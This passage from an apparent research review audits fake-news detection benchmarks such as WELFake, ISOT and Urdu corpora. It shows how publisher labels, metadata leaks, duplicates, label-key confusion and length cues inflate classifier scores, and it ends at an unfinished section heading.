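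The McIntire set's labels also seem to depend on the outlet. One of its fake items is "You Can Smell Hillary's Fear", an opinion headline with no claim to fact-check, and one of its real items is a news report about John Kerry's trip to Paris. The merged file has similar cases. "Live at Truthdig", an item about two writers, has the same label as "Checkmating Obama", a piece originally published by the Jerusalem Post. Neither headline makes a claim that could be false.

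Only the BuzzFeed stories appear to have labels that someone gave one article at a time, and they make up 0.14% of the corpus.

### Whether merging removes the bias

Padalko and colleagues say that combining the four datasets reduces the bias of each, which can be true when the biases differ. For example, if fake headlines were longer than real ones in one half of a corpus and shorter by the same amount in the other half, length alone would not predict the label in the merged corpus.

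Merging does not cancel the link between publisher and label in this way. If each publisher has only real or only fake articles, the publisher determines the label, and the mutual information between the two is at its maximum both in each component and in the merged corpus, where it is about 0.999 bits given WELFake's class balance. It would be lower only if the same publisher's articles were labelled real in one component and fake in another, or if enough articles had been checked individually, and 101 are far too few.

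Merging changes how much a classifier gains from recognising any one publisher. A rule that identifies Reuters articles perfectly and calls everything else fake makes no mistakes on ISOT. On WELFake, assuming that ISOT is inside it and the other components have no Reuters articles, the rule gets 37,106 fake and 21,417 real articles right and the other 13,611 real ones wrong. Its accuracy is 81% and its macro F1 is 0.80. Always answering "fake" would give an accuracy of 51%, so recognising a single news agency closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the reported 96.73%.

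Merging the datasets makes a classifier learn several house styles instead of one, and Verhoeven and colleagues' findings suggest that this diversity may help. Another advantage is that 52% of ISOT articles and 50% of the other articles combined are fake, so knowing whether an article came from ISOT reveals almost nothing about its label.

But the merger also removed the information needed to check for a publisher shortcut. WELFake's four columns are a serial number, the title, the text and the label. It omits the Kaggle set's author column and doesn't record each article's publisher or original component. To make a source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both the training and test sets, researchers must first match the articles to the original collections or infer the publishers from the text.

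### Scores for headlines, bodies and both

*An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (2025), published in the journal *Mathematics*, measured how much of the score depends on each part of an article. It trained five classifiers on WELFake three times, on the headlines, on the bodies and on both together. Two of the classifiers were logistic regression and a random forest. The third, LightGBM, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The fourth, a GRU (gated recurrent unit), is a neural network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. The fifth, ALBERT, is a transformer kept compact by using the same weights in every layer.

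All five classifiers received the same cleaned text, in lower case and without web addresses, hashtags, punctuation, digits or stop words. Words were also reduced to their dictionary form, so "tweets" became "tweet". The three simpler classifiers used TF-IDF weights for at most 1,000 words and word pairs. The two neural networks took the words in order, up to a fixed limit of about 200 tokens. The articles were split at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the macro F1 on the test set.

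| Classifier | Headline | Body | Headline and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | above 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | above 0.92 | 0.93 |
| LightGBM | 0.83 | above 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GRU | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ALBERT | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

WELFake headlines average 12 words before stop-word removal. Random guessing would score about 0.50. Using only the remaining headline words, ALBERT achieves nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random guessing that it achieves with both headline and body. Its headline-only model has a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

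The paper attributes the gain from adding the body to richer context. But WELFake articles average about 770 words, so the neural networks apparently received only the opening of most of them, even with stop words deleted. ALBERT's score of 0.99 cannot depend on evidence late in an article. The networks would still have received the place and agency, which wire reports give in their first words.

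The comparison applies McNemar's test to each pair of classifiers, using only the articles that exactly one of the two got wrong. If classifier A alone is wrong on n₁ articles and B alone on n₂, the statistic is (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂), and values above about 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For example, counts of 300 and 260 give 2.86, which is not significant. On headlines, the difference between LightGBM and logistic regression was not significant (p = 0.33), but ALBERT's lead over every other classifier was. All the tests use the same random split, so they cannot detect a shortcut that every classifier uses.

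### What the headline models can still use

Capitals and punctuation cannot explain the scores, because the cleaning removed both. Headline length is still available, at least to the neural networks, but length alone is unlikely to give even the simple classifiers their scores. If lengths are normally distributed, a classifier using only length needs a standardised difference of about 2 between the classes to reach 84% accuracy. With a standard deviation of 4 words within each class, as in the earlier invented example, the averages would have to differ by 8 words. If the overall average were 12, one class would average roughly 8 words and the other 16. The paper does not break headline length down by class, but a gap that large would be extraordinary, so word choice must account for most of the score.

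*Benchmarking Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Fake News Detection* (2025), a preprint from the same month, compared the same five classifiers on WELFake's headlines alone, reported the same macro F1 scores, and listed the most influential words. "Video" was the strongest predictor in all three simpler classifiers. Random forest and LightGBM also ranked "york", "new", "breaking", "watch", "say", "house" and "tweet" highly. Logistic regression gave a lot of weight to "lol", "wow", "hilarious", "oops", "whoa" and "crooked".

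Several of these words look like habits of particular websites. If a site adds a tag such as "[VIDEO]" to its headlines, cleaning removes the brackets but keeps the word. Yudanto and colleagues deleted "video" from their Indonesian headlines for this reason. The preprint interprets "new" and "york" as frequent mentions of New York, but they might also come from the name of the newspaper, which web pages often add to the end of a headline. The classifier would then be relying on the publisher's name, and counting the headlines that end with "The New York Times" would show how often this could happen. "Say" may come from attributions in agency headlines ("..., minister says"), since the cleaning shortened "says".

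None of these words can produce a high score alone. Suppose "video" appears in 10% of fake headlines and 0.5% of real ones, and the classes are equally large. A rule that labels every headline with "video" fake and all others real correctly labels 10% of the fake headlines and 99.5% of the real ones, an accuracy of about 55%. A score of 0.84 has to come from hundreds of words with small effects, including names and topics that one group of publishers covers more than the other.

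*An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* reports that, for headline and body together, "said" was by far the most important word for random forest and LightGBM, followed by "image" and "washington". Day names, "october", "email" and "twitter" also ranked highly. Logistic regression spread its weight more evenly over terms such as "com", "follow", "image", "pic", "didnt" and "dont".

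"Said" may reflect actual reporting as well as house style, since reporters who quote their sources use it constantly. "Washington" may simply be where a wire report was filed. "Image", "com", "pic" and "follow" look like leftovers from web pages, such as picture credits and invitations to follow an account. "October" seems unrelated to truth, and it would be a dataset artefact if many of the fake articles came from a short period, as the BS Detector collection did.

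"Didnt" and "dont" show how cleaning can turn a small difference in style into a cue. Lists of stop words usually spell "don't" with an apostrophe, so once the apostrophe is gone, "dont" no longer matches the list and stays in the text, while "do not" is removed entirely. The paper interprets these words as signs of informal or viral writing. But ISOT's fake articles had already lost their apostrophes, so "didnt" may partly reflect how the data was prepared.

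Importance scores from decision trees show that "said" matters but not which class it points to. The word "reuters" is absent from the top three, although it opened most of the real articles and so ought to rank first. Either the cleaning removed it in a step the paper does not describe, or it is missing from many articles in the merged corpus. There is no word list for ALBERT, the best classifier, because the researchers gave up on SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, after more than 100 hours of computing. They report more errors on articles from underrepresented sources, which is what a publisher shortcut would produce, but they did not analyse the errors systematically.

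Two controls would be easy to run. One is to delete outlet names, tags such as "video" and the remains of web addresses from every headline, retrain, and report how much the score drops. The other is to match WELFake's articles to the four original collections, then train on three and test on the fourth. This would be a harder test than a random split, though the training and test sets would still share publishers if their collections drew on the same websites.

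### Duplicates, empty titles and empty bodies

*An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* gives WELFake's relative lack of noise as one reason for choosing it, but reports 558 articles without a title and 783 without a body. The researchers removed incomplete and duplicate entries before training. Under 2% of the corpus has a missing field, but if most of these articles belonged to one class, a classifier could use a missing headline as a cue.

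Duplicates are more common than empty titles or bodies. *When Benchmarks Mislead* removed duplicates and incomplete entries, which cut the corpus by 9,013 articles (12.5%) to 63,121. At most 1,341 of those removed had an empty title or body, so at least 7,672 were duplicates. The Zenodo record gives 78,098 entries for the data file, of which only 72,134 are used, and this difference is also unexplained.

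Duplicates matter because a random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set, and a classifier can get the test copy right by remembering it. Padalko and colleagues used 80% of WELFake for training and 20% for testing, and the preprocessing they describe does not include removing duplicates. The possible effect on their 97.66% has an upper limit. In the worst case, all 9,013 removed entries were second copies in pairs, so that 18,026 articles, 25% of the corpus, had a twin. Each test article with a twin would have an 80% chance of finding it in the training set, which makes 20% of the test set. If the model got all of those right, its accuracy on the rest would be

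(0.9766 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.971.

Exact duplicates could therefore have inflated the score by at most about 0.6 points. Removing them leaves near-duplicates, such as two versions of a story with slightly different wording, which might add a little more. Even so, repeated articles explain only a small part of scores this high.

### Which label means fake

The file labels the two classes 0 and 1, and its users disagree about which number means fake. According to the Zenodo record, 0 means fake and 1 means real. Copies of the dataset elsewhere use the same labels, as do *When Benchmarks Mislead* and the 2025 preprint on headlines. *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, which came out 12 days after the preprint, uses 1 for fake and 0 for real.

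The articles support the second reading. In the raw file, two Reuters reports have the label 0, one about police charges in Catalonia that opens "MADRID (Reuters)" and one about the British government's plans for the period after Brexit. "Checkmating Obama" and the Truthdig item have the label 1. If 0 meant fake, the corpus would be labelling ordinary Reuters reports as fake, whereas ISOT labels them as real. Four articles are a tiny sample, but it is hard to explain the labels on the two Reuters reports any other way.

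A remark by Padalko and colleagues fits this as well. They give the usual totals, with more fake articles than real ones, but also say that real articles outnumber fake ones. Someone who counted the labels in the file and applied the Zenodo key would conclude the latter if label 1 were the larger class. Since fake is the larger class in the published totals, 1 would then mean fake. Anyone with the file can check this by counting the labels, since the one with 37,106 articles should be fake.

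Swapping the key doesn't change accuracy, macro F1 or ROC-AUC as long as training and testing use the same one, because these measures treat the two classes symmetrically. The preprint and the journal paper could therefore report the same scores with opposite keys, and a good score doesn't show that the key is right. Precision and recall for "fake" do change, because with the wrong key they are actually the precision and recall for the real class.

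Reversing the label key also reverses every description of the classes. Suppose that headlines with label 1 average 14 words and those with label 0 average 10, and that label 1 also has more words in capitals. If 1 means fake, this agrees with what Horne and Adalı found for political news. If 0 means fake, the same file seems to show that fake headlines are shorter and have fewer words in capitals, and a researcher might report that the earlier finding had failed to replicate. *When Benchmarks Mislead* describes WELFake's fake articles as longer than its real ones, but they would be shorter with the other key. Claims about how WELFake's fake articles differ from its real ones are hard to use unless the paper states its key.

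The published numbers on duplicates are consistent with either label key. After cleaning, *When Benchmarks Mislead* had 34,791 articles with label 0 and 28,330 with label 1. With the Zenodo key, cleaning removed 6% of the fake articles and 19% of the real ones. With the key that the Reuters reports support, it removed 24% of the fake articles and less than 1% of the real ones, so nearly all the duplicates are fake articles. The fake share of the corpus then falls from 51% to 45%.

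Mistakenly reversing WELFake's labels does the most damage when the corpus is used with another dataset. If a classifier is trained on WELFake with reversed labels and tested on a correctly labelled dataset, its right and wrong predictions swap, so an accuracy of 95% becomes 5%. This mismatch is one possible reason for the near-zero F1 that *When Benchmarks Mislead* reports for transfer from WELFake to ISOT.

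## The ISOT corpus: an audit of a 99% score

ISOT probably makes up most of WELFake, and its flaws are easier to study because a single publisher supplied all the real articles. ISOT is named after the Information Security and Object Technology research group at the University of Victoria in Canada. It has 21,417 articles labelled real and 23,481 labelled fake, dated between 2015 and 2018 and mostly about politics. Each record has a headline, a body, a subject and a date. In September 2026 Verma audited a widely used Kaggle copy called "Fake and Real News".

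The ISOT research lab describes the truthful articles as coming from "different legitimate news sites". This is misleading, because they all come from Reuters, according to *corpus_isot_fake_news*, a version of the data packaged for the programming language R. The fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) nevertheless lists ISOT among the datasets with article-level labels. Readers who believe that will take a score of 99% to mean that a classifier agrees with people who judged the articles one by one, when it actually agrees with labels based on where the articles were published.

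Verma used four simple linear classifiers and changed the data and how it was split. The classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine and the passive-aggressive classifier. The last of these goes through the training articles one at a time and changes its term weights only when it gets an article wrong or nearly wrong, by the smallest amount that corrects the mistake. On a random split, after the cleaning described below, it had the best F1, 0.9905, with 68 errors in 7,766 test articles. Naive Bayes had the worst, 0.9558.

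To check the code, Verma shuffled the labels at random and repeated the experiment. ROC-AUC dropped to 0.497, so the high scores don't come from a programming error. The linear experiments took about twelve minutes in total on one processor, so researchers who use ISOT can easily run the same controls.

### Leaks that preprocessing can remove

The subject field alone reveals the label, because no subject occurs in both classes.

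| Label | Subjects and number of articles |
|---|---|
| Real | politicsNews (11,272), worldnews (10,145) |
| Fake | News (9,050), politics (6,841), left-news (4,459), Government News (1,570), US_News (783), Middle-east (778) |

Verma trained logistic regression on this field alone, with a vocabulary of nine words, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. This control is a metadata-only baseline, a partial-input baseline that gets no article text. If it scores well, results from any model that received the same field aren't evidence of what the model learned from the text. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, a blog post about a separate run on the same corpus, reports the same perfect score from subject and date. In that run, adding the subject to a text classifier raised its F1 from 0.998 to 1.000.

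*FakeSwarm* (2023) mistakenly describes the subject categories of the two classes as overlapping and concludes that subjects cannot help to tell fake news from real. Similar names may have caused the confusion, since "politics" is a label for fake articles and "politicsNews" is one for real articles. Dates also leak a little, because 2,926 of the fake articles (12%) fall outside the period that the real ones cover.

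The news agency's name predicts an article's label almost as well as its subject does. Reuters reports usually open with a city and "(Reuters)", and Verma found this tag in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels articles real if they contain the tag and fake otherwise would misclassify about 180 of the 44,898 articles. Its F1 would be 0.996, higher than the 0.9935 of logistic regression on the unmodified headlines and bodies. *FakeSwarm* had removed this cue. Verma deleted the opening line and every other mention of the agency from both classes.

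The third leak is repetition. When compared by body text, 6,026 of the fake articles and 225 of the real ones are duplicates. In a random split of the unmodified corpus, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training set. The blog post reports only 211 exact duplicates, presumably because that count required whole records to match, including subject and date. If so, most of the repeated stories appear under more than one subject or date.

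Nearly all the articles that cleaning removed from WELFake had label 1. This imbalance closely resembles ISOT's, which is further evidence that WELFake contains ISOT and that its label 1 means fake.

The table shows what Verma got from logistic regression after removing the leaks. The subject and date were left out of all four versions.

| Text given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Headline and body, unmodified | 0.9935 |
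| Without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Without the agency name | 0.9886 |
| Without either | 0.9814 |

Removing both lowers the score by 1.21 points, which nearly triples its distance from a perfect score, from 0.0065 to 0.0186. But the classifier still scores 0.98, which should not be possible on a test of veracity without evidence, so the three leaks cannot be the main reason the corpus is easy. The small effect of the duplicates makes sense, because a classifier that gets 98% of unfamiliar articles right has little to gain from training on some of them.

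Two smaller leaks remain. Verma matched duplicates only if their cleaned text was identical, so two versions of a story that differ by one sentence can still be split between training and test, and the 19.4% is a minimum. Also, 835 fake articles but only one real article have a body shorter than 50 characters. Removing articles of ten words or fewer, as *corpus_isot_fake_news* does, deletes 653 fake articles and one real one. Verma joined headline and body and dropped only texts under 20 characters, so most of the nearly empty fake articles probably stayed in as headlines alone, though they are too few to explain much of the score.

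### What remains after the leaks

Verma next tested whether the remaining signal was concentrated in a few removable words or spread through the whole text, partly by varying how the text was represented. Nine versions of the word counts, with vocabularies from 5,000 to about 175,000 terms, all gave an F1 between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary scored highest. Headlines alone gave 0.927 and bodies alone 0.977.

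Another control is the small-sample baseline, which trains the same classifier on a small part of the data and tests it on the full test set.

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 2,717 | 0.958 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

With 135 articles, the classifier scores barely better than the 0.63 it would get by calling everything fake. With 543 articles, 2% of the training data, it already scores 0.933. A linear classifier starts with no knowledge of the world, and 543 articles cannot teach it enough facts to check thousands of others, but they can teach it how Reuters writes. Verma points out that 543 articles yield 95% of the score from the full training set. However, the distance from a perfect score is more than three times as large with 543 articles as with all of them, so the classifier keeps learning useful details as more articles are added.

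In the word-deletion control, Verma ranked single words by the absolute value of their coefficients and deleted the top ones from the vocabulary, along with all two-word phrases that contained them.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The strongest word is "said". Six of the top twenty are typical of web pages ("video", "image", "featured", "read", "watch" and "getty"), four are the weekdays from Tuesday to Friday, and seven belong to political news ("washington", "obama", "hillary", "gop", "republican", "minister" and "america"). The other two are "just" and "like". Verma names some of the strongest terms for each class, and the blog post adds a few from a model whose input still included the agency's name.

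| Source | Points to "real" | Points to "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Verma | "said", the names of weekdays, "factbox" | "video", "featured image", "getty images", "watch" |
| *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* | "reuters", "said", "washington reuters" | "image", "getty" |

The weekdays probably appear because the agency dates events within a sentence ("the minister said on Tuesday"). "Factbox" is a heading for background summaries. "Featured image" and "Getty Images" are left over from picture captions and credits. A fake story without a picture credit would lack one of the strongest signs the classifier uses to identify fakes. Several of these words were also among the most important in the WELFake experiments, as one would expect if ISOT is part of that corpus.

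Deleting a thousand words lowers the score by 5.5 points, far more than removing the leaks did, but the remaining 0.926 is still high. Verma concludes that the shortcut is the general style of agency copy as opposed to web copy, and that filtering words will not remove it. The experiment supports this for the linear classifier, but it does not rule out that some of the remaining words help indicate whether an article is true, such as those that show a reporter quoting sources.

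Capital letters and punctuation contributed almost nothing to these results, because Verma's linear pipeline lowercases the text and removes all punctuation except apostrophes. A researcher who followed the usual advice, lowercasing ISOT's headlines and removing its exclamation marks, would therefore still get an F1 of 0.98.

ISOT's fake articles lack apostrophes, which may matter, but Verma did not test this. None of the twenty strongest words is a spelling such as "dont", so the effect on the linear classifier is probably minor.

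### Splitting by subject and by date

A random split cannot expose a publisher shortcut, so Verma tried two other ways of dividing the cleaned corpus. In the topic-disjoint split, no subject occurs in both training and test. The training articles come from politicsNews (real) and News, politics and left-news (fake). The test articles come from worldnews (real) and Government News, US_News and Middle-east (fake). The validation articles come from the training subjects, because someone who applies a classifier to new material has no labels for it yet.

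The date split orders the articles by publication date and uses the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the latest 20% for testing. It includes only the period in which both classes have articles.

Fake articles make up 46.1% of the random test set but 11.9% of the topic-disjoint one and 11.3% of the one split by date. Because F1 depends on this proportion, Verma reports two more versions of the score.

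Threshold-oracle F1 is the highest F1 that any cutoff could produce from the classifier's scores. Finding this cutoff requires the test labels, so nobody could use it in practice. Comparing threshold-oracle F1 with the F1 at the actual cutoff shows how much of a low F1 is due to a badly placed cutoff. If the best cutoff also gives a low F1, the classifier has ranked many articles wrongly.

Prior-matched F1 keeps the original cutoff and changes the test set. Verma kept all the fake articles and drew just enough real ones at random to make 46.1% of the set fake again. With n fake articles and a target fake share π*, this takes n(1 − π*)/π* real ones. The reported value is the average F1 over 20 draws.

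The table gives the results for the passive-aggressive classifier and for DistilBERT.

| Split | Model | F1 | Oracle F1 | Prior-matched F1 | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Linear | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random | DistilBERT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Topic | Linear | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
| Topic | DistilBERT | 0.259 | 0.802 | 0.689 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
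| Date | Linear | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| Date | DistilBERT | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

The linear classifier's prior-matched F1 is the same on the date split as on the random split, so splitting by date adds almost no information. Researchers often recommend training on older articles and testing on newer ones because it is more realistic, but here both sets come from the same publishers, and Verma infers that house style hardly changed between 2016 and 2017. A classifier that has learned to recognise Reuters can therefore do just as well on articles published a few months later.

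### How much of the fall comes from the class prior

Under the topic split, the linear classifier's F1 falls by 18.4 points. Verma attributes most of the drop to the class prior and a misplaced cutoff, since matching the prior brings F1 back to 0.943. The published rates imply that the test set had 1,314 fake and 9,710 real articles, and that the classifier correctly flagged 1,248 of the fake ones. It also flagged 532 real articles as fake, which is 5.5% of them, compared with 0.6% on the random split. About 30% of the articles it labeled fake were real Reuters reports.

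The same counts give the prior-matched F1 without any resampling. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, compute the precision that a classifier would have if the share of fakes were π₀ instead of the actual π:

precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

TP is the number of fakes caught and FP the number of false alarms. With π = 0.119 and π₀ = 0.461, w is 0.158, so the 532 false alarms count as 84. Precision becomes 0.937 and F1 0.943, which agrees with Verma's average over 20 draws.

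However, how much of the drop in F1 is due to the prior (the share of fakes) depends on which change is made first. If the error rates worsen first, F1 falls from 0.991 on the random split to 0.943. Lowering the share of fakes then takes it down to 0.807, so the prior seems to account for nearly 14 of the 18 points. If the share of fakes is lowered first, F1 falls only to 0.973, and the worse error rates account for the remaining 17 points.

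Both calculations are correct, because the two changes multiply each other's effect. When real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one, a tenfold rise in the false alarm rate does much more harm than in a balanced test. The date split has almost the same share of fakes as the topic split, yet the linear classifier's F1 there is 0.977, which confirms that a low prior does little damage by itself. Even with the best possible cutoff, F1 is only 0.889 on the topic split, against 0.981 on the date split. Verma's explanation therefore understates the classifier's weakness.

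Average precision falls from 0.9995 to 0.9475 under the topic split, which raises a similar question because the metric depends on the share of positive cases. Verma calls the fall a genuine loss of 5.2 points because average precision needs no cutoff and, in Verma's view, is unaffected by that share. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built two test sets with identical scores within each class, one with 50% positive cases and one with 1%. ROC-AUC was 0.866 in both, while average precision was 0.884 in the balanced set and 0.354 in the other.

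The loss in average precision on the topic split is still real, since the date split has nearly the same share of fakes and an average precision of 0.9964. But the size of the loss depends on that share. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, a ROC-AUC of 0.987 would mean an average precision of roughly 0.94 with 12% fakes and 0.98 with 46%, so the classifier would have lost less than two points in a balanced test. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the share of fakes, fell by 1.2 points.

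The right figure depends on the purpose. Prior-matched F1 is suited to testing whether the classifier has become worse at telling the classes apart. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a reference share close to the actual one, so that the measure stays meaningful for the application. But a moderator whose stream contained about 12% fake articles would see the precision of 0.70 and the F1 of 0.81.

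### What the topic split tests

The topic split is not source-disjoint, because the real articles in both the training and test sets come from Reuters. The agency's house style therefore still predicts the label, which may well be why the linear classifier kept a ROC-AUC of 0.987. Verma suggests that a split by publisher would be cleaner if the corpus recorded publishers. Such a record would not help with the real class, because dividing the Reuters articles puts the same publisher in both sets, and keeping them together leaves one set without real news.

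The fake articles may not come from separate sources either. The three test subjects have 3,131 fake articles in the original corpus, and about 1,300 were left after Verma removed duplicates. More than half were copies of other articles in the corpus, so the subjects seem to be loose categories rather than distinct websites. The split also changes the topic, from American politics to foreign affairs among the real articles, and Verma acknowledges that it changes several things at once. The results show that the classifier's rule is fragile, but not how much of the drop in score comes from topic and how much from source.

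DistilBERT's results show the effect of topic more clearly. It was the better model on the random split, but its F1 fell to 0.259 under the topic split. It caught all but one of the 1,314 fakes, but labelled about 7,500 of the 9,710 Reuters reports fake. A plausible reason is that every real article in its training set was a Reuters report on American politics. A rule that labels an article real if it looks like Reuters on American politics, and fake otherwise, makes no mistakes on such data but labels most foreign news fake.

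Unlike the linear classifier, DistilBERT had access to punctuation. If its input still contained the marks that Norman found only in ISOT's real articles, the model had a perfect cue that would have worked on foreign news too. Since it failed there, it must have relied mostly on something else.

The validation score did not reveal this failure because the validation articles had the same subjects as the training articles. It was 0.9995, higher than on the random split. Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which change the order of training and other chance elements. Under the topic split, test F1 averaged 0.258, while validation F1 stayed above 0.999. A researcher who chose between the two models by validation score would have chosen DistilBERT, which flagged three quarters of a news agency's reports as fake.

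Part of the collapse comes from the cutoff. With the best cutoff, DistilBERT would have reached 0.802, and its ROC-AUC of 0.965 means it still ranked most fakes above most real articles. But it scored below the linear classifier on every measure that takes the prior into account, and its average precision was lower with all five seeds. The ranking varied considerably between seeds (average precision 0.861, standard deviation 0.057), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Doubling the input limit from 256 to 512 tokens changed F1 by only 0.0001 on the random split, so input length is not the explanation.

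Verma interprets this as a sign that the model uses extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more precisely. The ISOT data fit that reading, but they come from one fairly small transformer with two rounds of training and no search for better settings, so they do not show that larger models would behave the same way.

### From ISOT to LIAR

A cross-corpus test avoids some of these problems by changing the publishers of both the real and the fake texts. Verma trained the models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short statements rated by PolitiFact. Verma counted three of the six verdicts ("pants on fire", "false" and "barely true") as fake and the other three as real, so 43.6% of the 1,267 test statements were fake.

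| Model | ROC-AUC on LIAR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 | 0.524 |
| Passive-aggressive | 0.562 | 0.541 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 | 0.549 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of fake and real items that a model classifies correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. Labeling every statement real would have been correct for 56.4% of them, a higher accuracy than any of the models reached. The passive-aggressive classifier was correct for 52.0%. Its published precision and recall imply that it labeled about two thirds of the statements fake, perhaps because few resemble an agency report.

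The ROC-AUC values are only slightly above chance. For a test set of this size, the standard error around 0.5 is about 0.016, so DistilBERT's 0.569 is roughly four standard errors above it. Some of what was learned from ISOT carries over, but far too little to be useful.

Verma calls this the decisive test, which seems too strong. The statements in LIAR average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so the classifiers had far less text to work with, and little of it looked like their training data. Every statement contained at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, but one shared word is weak evidence of similarity. Results collected by Oshikawa and colleagues also show that LIAR is hard for models trained on it. Even a classifier with some real skill at judging whole articles might therefore have scored close to chance. Verma accepts that the test changes source and length together and proposes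 repeating it with articles from another corpus. Kishi and colleagues had run such a test a few months earlier, and their ISOT-trained model did badly on articles too.

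## Article length: an Urdu corpus and transfer between WELFake and ISOT

Real and fake articles can differ in length, just as headlines can. They hardly do in ISOT, but the gap is large in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 news items in Urdu. Harris, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Ax-to-Grind Urdu* that its fake items average 117 words and its real ones 35. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Muhammad Abdullah Haroon argues that a model trained on this corpus learns to treat long texts as fake, and then fails on a corpus where real articles are long too.

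The table gives the average number of words per item in the four news corpora that Haroon used.

| Corpus | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu) | 35 | 117 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu) | about 160 | about 170 |
| ISOT (English) | 395 | 429 |
| WELFake (English), as Haroon reads its labels | 679 | 893 |

In some corpora, fake items are shorter than real ones. *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* (2023) found that real COVID-19 items averaged 30 words and fake ones 21. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that human-written real articles are about ten times as long as human-written fake ones in the PolitiFact++ collection, but that the two are close in length in its sister collection, GossipCop++. A length rule learned on one of these corpora could therefore be useless on another or favour the wrong class.

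### How the Urdu imbalance arose

Harris and colleagues took the real items from the websites of newspapers and broadcasters in Pakistan and India. The fake ones came from sites such as Vishvas News and Sachee Khabar, from crowdsourcing, and from captions of fake videos and images on social networks. They don't explain the difference in length. Haroon attributes it to the fact that genuine breaking news tends to be brief agency copy, whereas misinformation sites publish long opinion pieces.

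I doubt that this is the main reason, because 35 words is very short for a news article. Articles from BBC Urdu, one of the sources of Ax-to-Grind's real items, average about 1,500 words according to *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (2022). One of the real examples that Harris and colleagues print is a single line saying that parliament must decide whether to postpone an election, followed by the name of the politician who said it. Ali, Pfahringer and Smith (2025), in *Fake News Classification in Urdu*, describe the whole corpus as short headlines. The collectors probably copied headlines or summaries for the real class and longer texts for part of the fake class. If so, the length gap is a dataset artefact and reveals little about how real and fake news differ in Urdu.

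The averages also exaggerate the typical difference. Haroon counted tokens, the pieces of words that the model reads, and found a mean of 96 per item but a median of 39. The longest 5% of items have at least 545 tokens each and contain nearly a third of all the text. Even if every item in the longest tenth were fake, at least four fifths of the fake items would have no more than 193 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A fairly small number of very long fakes therefore accounts for much of the gap.

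### Transfer between the two Urdu corpora

Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on text in 100 languages. On a random split of Ax-to-Grind, it reached an F1 of 0.929, compared with 0.860 for logistic regression on TF-IDF features. Ali and colleagues got similar results on the same corpus, 0.91 with XLM-RoBERTa and 0.88 with a linear support vector machine.

The second corpus, Notri-Fact, has 13,388 articles, split almost evenly between real and fake, with each headline joined to its body. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.954 when trained and tested on it. But the model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 13,350 (99.7%) of the Notri-Fact articles fake. This is a predicted-label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every item the same label. The model trained on Notri-Fact did not collapse on Ax-to-Grind, where it reached an F1 of 0.771.

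A length rule would explain both results. Notri-Fact's articles are nearly five times as long as the average real item in Ax-to-Grind, so a rule that long articles are fake would label almost all of them fake. Length is of little use to a model trained on Notri-Fact, so it must rely on wording, some of which carries over to Ax-to-Grind. The score of 0.771 suggests that Ax-to-Grind's classes are fairly easy to separate without length.

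However, other rules would produce the same collapse. If the real items in Ax-to-Grind are headlines, the model may have learned that headline grammar means "real", a rule that would fail on Notri-Fact because its articles are mostly ordinary prose. The topics also differ, with politics dominating Ax-to-Grind and cricket and films prominent in Notri-Fact. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) point out that a change of dataset usually changes the topic, genre, source, period and labelling method together, and they decline to attribute a failed transfer to any one of these.

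Haroon also reports that a sarcasm detector trained on tweets collapsed when tested on forum posts, and again blames length because the posts are 3.5 times as long. But ironic and non-ironic tweets have almost the same average length (13.8 and 13.7 words), so the model had no length difference to learn. If the result is sound, a model can collapse without a length cue in its training data. The result may not be sound, because Haroon writes in one place that the experiment was repeated several times with the same outcome, and in another that it was never completed because of a technical error.

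### What capping the articles at 50 words can show

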